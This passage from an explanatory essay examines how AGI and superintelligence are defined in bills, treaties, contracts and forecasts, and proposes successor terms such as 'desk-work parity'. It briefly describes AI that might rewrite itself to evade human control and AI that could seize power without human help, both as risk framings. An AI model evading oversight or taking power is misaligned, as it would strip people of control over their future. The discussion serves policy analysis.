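- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might evade human control.

The bill's definition requires agency, which Bostrom's arguably doesn't, but sets a much lower standard of ability. It would exclude an adviser far wiser than any human expert if the adviser only answered questions, but could include an agent about as capable as an ordinary office worker if the agent might rewrite its own code to avoid supervision. Because the bill's definition includes some potential for loss of control, the risk from "superintelligence" would look higher under it than under a definition based on ability alone.

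Under the bill, developers must submit a model for evaluation if they trained it with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it meets the definition of superintelligence. That definition mainly sets out what officials should study and prepare for, so a disagreement about whether a particular model qualifies would not stop them from testing it.

### From a prohibition to a compute limit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. The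 signatories included the prominent deep learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

This description is good enough for a petition, because people can decide whether they want such systems without knowing exactly which ones would count. But it isn't enough for an inspector enforcing a ban on development, which has to apply before anyone has built a superintelligence. Nobody can tell from a half-finished training run whether it will produce one. The exception is also difficult to apply, since governments would have to decide what counts as scientific consensus and who should measure public support.

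Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to register any cluster of computers more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were among the leading AI chips of 2023.

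The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example used 36 times as much computing power as this treaty would allow. Nobody would call that model a superintelligence, and Meta released a similar one in 2024 without disaster. The draft's supporters would reply that the limit has to be well below the dangerous level, because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would require and better methods keep reducing the amount needed. For the same reason, the draft would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient.

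Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how likely and how bad one thinks a catastrophe would be. When a compute limit is used as a first filter, a developer whose harmless model is caught by mistake has to do some paperwork, whereas under the draft treaty nobody gets to use the model. Someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 50% might happily accept that loss, but someone who puts it at 0.1% would probably find it absurd.

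OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman have a less restrictive proposal, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement would need a scale that continues above the human level. A limit of "twice as capable as the best human" would be as ambiguous as the "twice as much" in the AI Futures Project's milestones, so a laboratory could comply with the limit under one reading and far exceed it under another.

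### Which definitions have changed an outcome?

The AGI clause clearly affected bargaining between Microsoft and OpenAI. In October 2025 Microsoft obtained rights to models built after AGI, which it needed only because the original contract would have ended its rights at that point. But OpenAI never formally declared that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft never lost a right or a payment because AGI had arrived. The clause mattered because both companies had to plan for such a declaration.

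The effect of the compute thresholds follows directly from the laws. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations must meet the EU's obligations for systemic risk unless it can rebut the presumption. If the EU had set the threshold at 10^26, the developer would have these obligations only if the Commission designated the model. It is much harder to show that the obligations have prevented any harm, or that a developer has trained a smaller model to avoid them.

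No government has adopted any of the proposals to prohibit superintelligence, so they have no legal effect yet, but their definitions could matter a great deal if a government did adopt one. The "Super Intelligence" order has changed the wording of government documents but not which systems the law covers.

It can be hard to tell whether a definition changed a political decision, as two California AI safety bills show. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. He objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26. But SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their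 models down and made it easier to hold them liable for serious harm, while SB 53 relies mainly on transparency. Those differences probably mattered more to Newsom than the definition did.

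## Should the terms be repaired, replaced or dropped?

OpenAI and Microsoft no longer need to argue about what AGI means, because their payments don't depend on it. Forecasters, researchers and journalists still use the term often. They could agree on one definition, replace the term with several narrower ones, give up AGI as a goal, or keep using the term loosely.

### Agreeing on one definition

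A shared definition would let people check announcements of AGI. In September 2026, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia suggested, without defining the term, that AGI had arrived, so nobody could prove them wrong. Standards have solved this kind of problem before. Thermometer makers in the eighteenth century used dozens of scales, and comparing temperatures from different places became much easier once most people had settled on two.

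A fixed standard can also settle some arguments. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers the standard that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. People sometimes reply that the models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right software around them. Todd answers that AGI doesn't exist until someone has built that software.

Writing a definition requires choices that no experiment can settle. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) classifies these choices and treats intelligence as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does.

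| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | AGI must be able to make coffee in an ordinary home | Only mental tasks count |
| Measurability | Include only what people can test | Include things nobody can test yet, such as the combined intelligence of humanity |
| Process or outcome | The system must work somewhat as a human mind does | Only the results matter |
| Social setting | Test each system alone | Test it among people and other systems |
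| Goals | Intelligence is skill at achieving any given goal | It includes judging which goals are worth pursuing |
| Tasks | Give most weight to language | Give most weight to logic and mathematics |
| Generality | Essential | Not required |
| Comparison with *g* | Look for one factor behind AI test scores | Don't assume there is one |

The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The *g* in the last row is a general factor that some psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that other causes could produce the same pattern, in machines as well as people.

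The table is useful as a checklist. Mara and Tom disagree about physical tasks, because Tom's AGI must be able to hold any job. Neither has said whether a team of a thousand copies would count as one system, so they could easily argue about that next.

Some of these choices could also influence what people build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect researchers who define intelligence as skill at achieving given goals to develop systems that can't question their instructions. They would like people to consider AI that can dissent. Someone who worries about AI with its own goals might well prefer AI that obeys.

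Calling a choice value-laden doesn't show that it is wrong, and once people have chosen a list of tasks, whether a system can do them is a question of fact. A single definition has a more serious problem, which is that people want to use it for several purposes. Morris and colleagues wanted their Levels of AGI to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one language would be best for all three.

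In *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, Grote and Huang find similar trade-offs elsewhere in the field. They support conceptual engineering, but they warn that improving a concept for one function can make it worse for another, and that machine-learning researchers are unlikely to adopt a concept they can't measure. For example, a good concept of fairness should cover people who face discrimination for a combination of reasons, such as race, religion and sex. But five characteristics with four groups each give 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people would average about ten people per combination, too few for reliable statistics.

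AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that AGI involves no sudden change in AI systems or their effects, so a company's declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to act, whatever the definition. But a threshold can be useful even if nothing changes suddenly when it is crossed. People don't become wiser voters on the day they turn eighteen, but elections still need a voting age. Countries also set different ages for voting, driving and retirement, which is a reason to doubt that a single AGI threshold would suit every purpose.

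### Scoring the definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a way to judge how well a definition could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. It has five criteria, each scored low, partial or high:

- Test: independent evaluators could establish whether a system qualifies.
- Breadth: a system must do well in many different fields, and nobody can choose the fields after seeing its results.
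- Autonomy: the definition states whether the system has to act on its own. Either answer is acceptable.
- Comparison: the definition states whom or what the system has to match.
- Stability: the rule keeps its meaning over time, and revisions don't apply to earlier results.

| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at many cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
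| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's skill learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain from a decision about whether a system qualifies, who makes that decision, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. The audit produces no score because an author with an interest in the decision can still write a good definition.

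The ARC-AGI tests show why stability and the audit are separate. The organisers openly replaced the first version with a harder one and gave their reasons, which is good practice under the audit. But nobody can directly compare scores on the two versions, so Chollet's definition gets only a partial score for stability.

Only the first definition in the table, which is based on performance, supported the claim that AI systems were already AGIs because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but across the whole range of abilities, so the claim sounds as demanding as their definition but requires much less.

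This result is less impressive than it looks, because nobody had proposed the first definition. Aguilera Briones assembled it from common ways of talking about AGI and didn't specify a list of tasks or a particular comparison group, as a real supporter might have, so the definition was bound to score badly.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and nobody has replicated the scores. Grouping the definitions differently led to the same conclusion, but the same person did the regrouping. Asking a few other people to score the same five definitions would be an easy first test. The scores apply only to settling public claims, and Aguilera Briones expects that people who want a forecast or an early warning would weight the criteria differently.

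### Using a separate term for each purpose

In *Verbal disputes*, Chalmers (2011) gives a test for whether people disagree about anything besides a word. They stop using the word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they can't, the dispute was merely verbal.

Mara and Tom already agree about what their system can do, so without the word "AGI" they would have only the contract left to argue about, and could discuss directly whether Mara's employer should go on paying. Chalmers accepts in *Verbal Disputes* that what a term ought to cover can be a serious practical question.

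The method gives a different result for the dispute between the AI Futures Project and people who expect AGI much later. If both sides stopped saying "AGI", they would still disagree about how quickly automated AI research would lead to AI that excels at everything else. Carnap thought many philosophical disputes were verbal, but Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, thinks more of them are about something real.

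Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, wants separate words for the different facets of intelligence. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls today's language models intelligent, while Yann LeCun has said they are not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks Hinton is judging their behaviour and LeCun their reasoning, so with separate words both could be partly right. Nguyen expects these words to make disagreements more precise, but not to end them.

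Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, recommends that people who predict a drastic change after AGI name the event they think will cause it. In her examples, fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as people could lead to massive, permanent job losses. AI that no longer needed people to supply its energy and chips could dispense with humans. If AI were conscious, that would change how we ought to treat it. These events could come decades apart, and some might never happen. In a LessWrong discussion of the piece, a reader adds that specific terms make it easier to prove a theory wrong.

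However, new terms can become as confusing as the terms they replace. "Transformative AI" was a new phrase with a stated definition, but most people who encountered it misunderstood it, and other researchers soon defined it differently. "Fully automated AI research" is also ambiguous, because it is unclear whether research counts as fully automated if people still choose the problems. Forecasters can apply Chalmers's method again to each new term, but they have to stop at some point, and it is sensible to stop when the remaining ambiguity would no longer change the forecast or the decision.

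### Giving up AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to more than the word. They think that pursuing AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and they describe six traps:

- People assume they agree on a goal when they don't.
- Vague goals make it hard to say what result would count against a claim.
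- Researchers present political and ethical choices as technical ones.
- Luck and incentives determine which goals researchers adopt.
- Developers rely on "generality" to postpone deciding what a system is for.
- Many of the people and disciplines that AI affects have no say in its goals.

They suggest that researchers should instead pursue many specific goals and let more people help choose them. The history of deep learning gives this some support, because most AI researchers neglected the approach for decades before it proved successful. A field that spreads its money across several approaches is less likely to miss one that works.

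Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a better definition of AGI that avoids these problems. But they think the term attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, though researchers have good ways to test whether a particular tool helps, say, hospital patients.

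Their argument is more persuasive about what researchers should aim for than about what forecasters and regulators need. Even if every university gave up AGI as a goal, several large companies would still be trying to build it, and anyone who wanted to estimate the danger or stop them would have to describe what they were building.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, accuse the companies of benefiting from the vagueness. They argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people trying to build it, and that claims about it are "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said we needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also believe that promises of AGI helped motivate the US House of Representatives to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate later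 rejected.

This is a good reason to ask who wrote a definition and what they gain from it, as Aguilera Briones does in the audit. It doesn't show that the systems are less capable than the companies say. Hanna and Bender described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words, but that description became hard to defend after AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Commercial interests also don't all favour early AGI. Under their old contract, OpenAI stood to gain if AGI came early, while Microsoft stood to gain if it came late.

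### Keeping the word vague

A vague term can be good enough when nothing depends on its exact boundaries. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and thinks the term was useful while AI was still far from all of them. In the early 2000s, when AI systems could read postcodes or filter spam, researchers who said "AGI" meant something much more capable and general, and their listeners understood them well enough.

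Loose ideas can also inspire research. Grote and Huang point out that "attention", a central mechanism in today's language models, seems to have come from the simple idea of concentrating on some things and ignoring others. Its inventors didn't need a detailed theory of how attention works in the brain.

Toner argues that AI has now passed some definitions of AGI but falls well short of others, so the term no longer identifies a single direction of progress. She is willing to keep using "superintelligence" for now because AI is still far enough from it. That may not last, since AI already far exceeds most people in some fields, and the proposed US bill and the petition for a ban define the word quite differently.

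Another post, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the confusion. A commenter mocks this reasoning by pointing out that people also disagree about what the second coming will look like, so it must be near too. The objection is fair if people disagree only about what AGI would be like. But arguments over whether a particular system already qualifies are better evidence that AGI is near, since nobody was having them about spam filters in 2005.

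### Three successors to "AGI"

Suppose a newspaper columnist writes that AGI will probably arrive by 2035, that it has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and that nobody should use it without a licence. The columnist has used "AGI" in a forecast, a risk estimate and a rule, and could replace it with a different term in each.

For the forecast, the term could be "desk-work parity". It would arrive in the first year when a commercially available AI system completes at least 450 of 500 projects as well as a competent professional would, for no more than the professional's fee. Judges who don't know who did the work would assess its quality. Every December, an organiser would draw the projects at random from a list of desk occupations fixed in 2026. Somebody has to pay for the tests in advance, or the forecast could depend on whether anyone runs them, as happened with Metaculus's Atari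 game. Luck would play a small part, since a system able to complete 88% of all such projects would have about one chance in ten of reaching 450.

For the risk estimate, the event should include situations in which people could lose control of their future, but not the loss itself. One candidate is "replacement-capable AI", AI systems that could together do the work of nearly all the people on whom a large country's economy, government and army depend, at a cost the country could afford. An AI that seized power would need these abilities to hold on to power without human help. A dictator could use such systems to rule without soldiers who might refuse orders, and companies and governments could adopt them until they no longer needed workers or voters.

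This definition implies agency, because running a country's institutions involves pursuing goals over time, but the AI could be entirely obedient. It doesn't imply that the change is fast or that one actor dominates, since twenty countries could reach this point over fifty years. It leaves out disasters that weaker AI could cause, so a researcher should also publish an estimate of the risk if there is no replacement-capable AI.

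The rule doesn't need to mention intelligence. It could apply to "covered models", meaning any model that a developer trains with more than 10^26 operations or that the regulator designates after testing it for specified dangerous abilities. A developer would need a licence to use a covered model, even inside the company, and the regulator would review the 10^26 threshold every year.

Carnap's criteria give these rough scores:

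| | Similarity to "AGI" | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk-work parity | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Replacement-capable AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Covered model | Low | High | Medium | High |

Desk-work parity is close to Mara's idea of AGI but not to Tom's. Forecasters could compare their predictions of it from year to year, but it reveals little about danger. Replacement-capable AI connects three routes to catastrophe that researchers often estimate separately, but nobody could say exactly when AI became able to replace "nearly all" the people. A model that only generated video could be a covered model, though hardly anyone would call it AGI.

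Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because exactness matters much more in the rule than in the risk estimate. Aguilera Briones adds to Carnap's criteria that whoever defines the term should be independent of the outcome. By that standard, an AI company shouldn't run the December tests or decide which abilities are dangerous.

Another weakness of the term "replacement-capable AI" is that such AI would probably come after the events that people should be watching for. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* makes this objection to high-level machine intelligence. The term is therefore suitable for organising a risk estimate but poorly suited to giving early warning.

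### Who could get them adopted?

Forecasting platforms could adopt desk-work parity immediately, because whoever writes a question also writes its definition. The tests would be harder to arrange. At $1,000 a project, paying professionals to provide a comparison would cost $500,000 a year, excluding judges' fees. A prize might attract sponsors and developers. Grote and Huang think that Chollet's definition of intelligence spread widely because it came with a benchmark, which became the basis of a million-dollar competition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more sceptical, because such benchmarks also give laboratories another score to compete on.

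Risk researchers could probably spread a new term among themselves. Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, all gave their probabilities using his definition of APS systems. Grote and Huang note that a few influential papers can change a concept in machine learning, but that changing ordinary language is slow and perhaps impossible.

Legislatures can impose a definition, and an exact one from computer science sometimes suits them. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much the results of an analysis can change when one person's data are added or removed. Two numbers set the strength of the protection, so companies and officials can negotiate over them. Grote and Huang report that businesses and governments increasingly use differential privacy.

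But most countries will have to work with definitions that others wrote. Aguilera Briones cites figures for 19 Latin American countries, which produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive only 1.12% of its investment in AI. Governments in this position can still check whether an imported definition suits them, reject revisions they dislike, and join the bodies that write standards. This would cost much less than building their own models.

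Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the public to take part too, for example through citizens' assemblies. They doubt that publishing the reasons for a definition is enough, because most people lack the expertise to develop an alternative. An assembly would be a reasonable way to decide which dangers justify requiring a licence, though it would be unsuitable for choosing between 450 projects and 460.

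The general public is unlikely to adopt any of the three terms. *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence* points out that people who haven't heard of a new definition will still understand the word in the old way. The change-of-subject objection applies here. A forecast of desk-work parity by 2031 is clear, but if a headline calls it a forecast of AGI, many readers will imagine a machine that can do anything a person can.

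The meaning of "AGI" has also changed. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes how common definitions dropped physical work after machines kept struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Restoring the earlier meaning would require adding physical work back to the definition.

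How much a new term changes the subject also depends on who is asking. The mother who wanted to know about her children's future work would learn something from a forecast of desk-work parity if they were training as accountants, but very little if they were training as nurses. Many people who ask whether AGI will be dangerous have something close to replacement-capable AI in mind. The term "covered model" does change the subject. This is harmless if officials use it only to decide which models need a licence, but a minister would mislead voters by telling them that the law had brought AGI under control.
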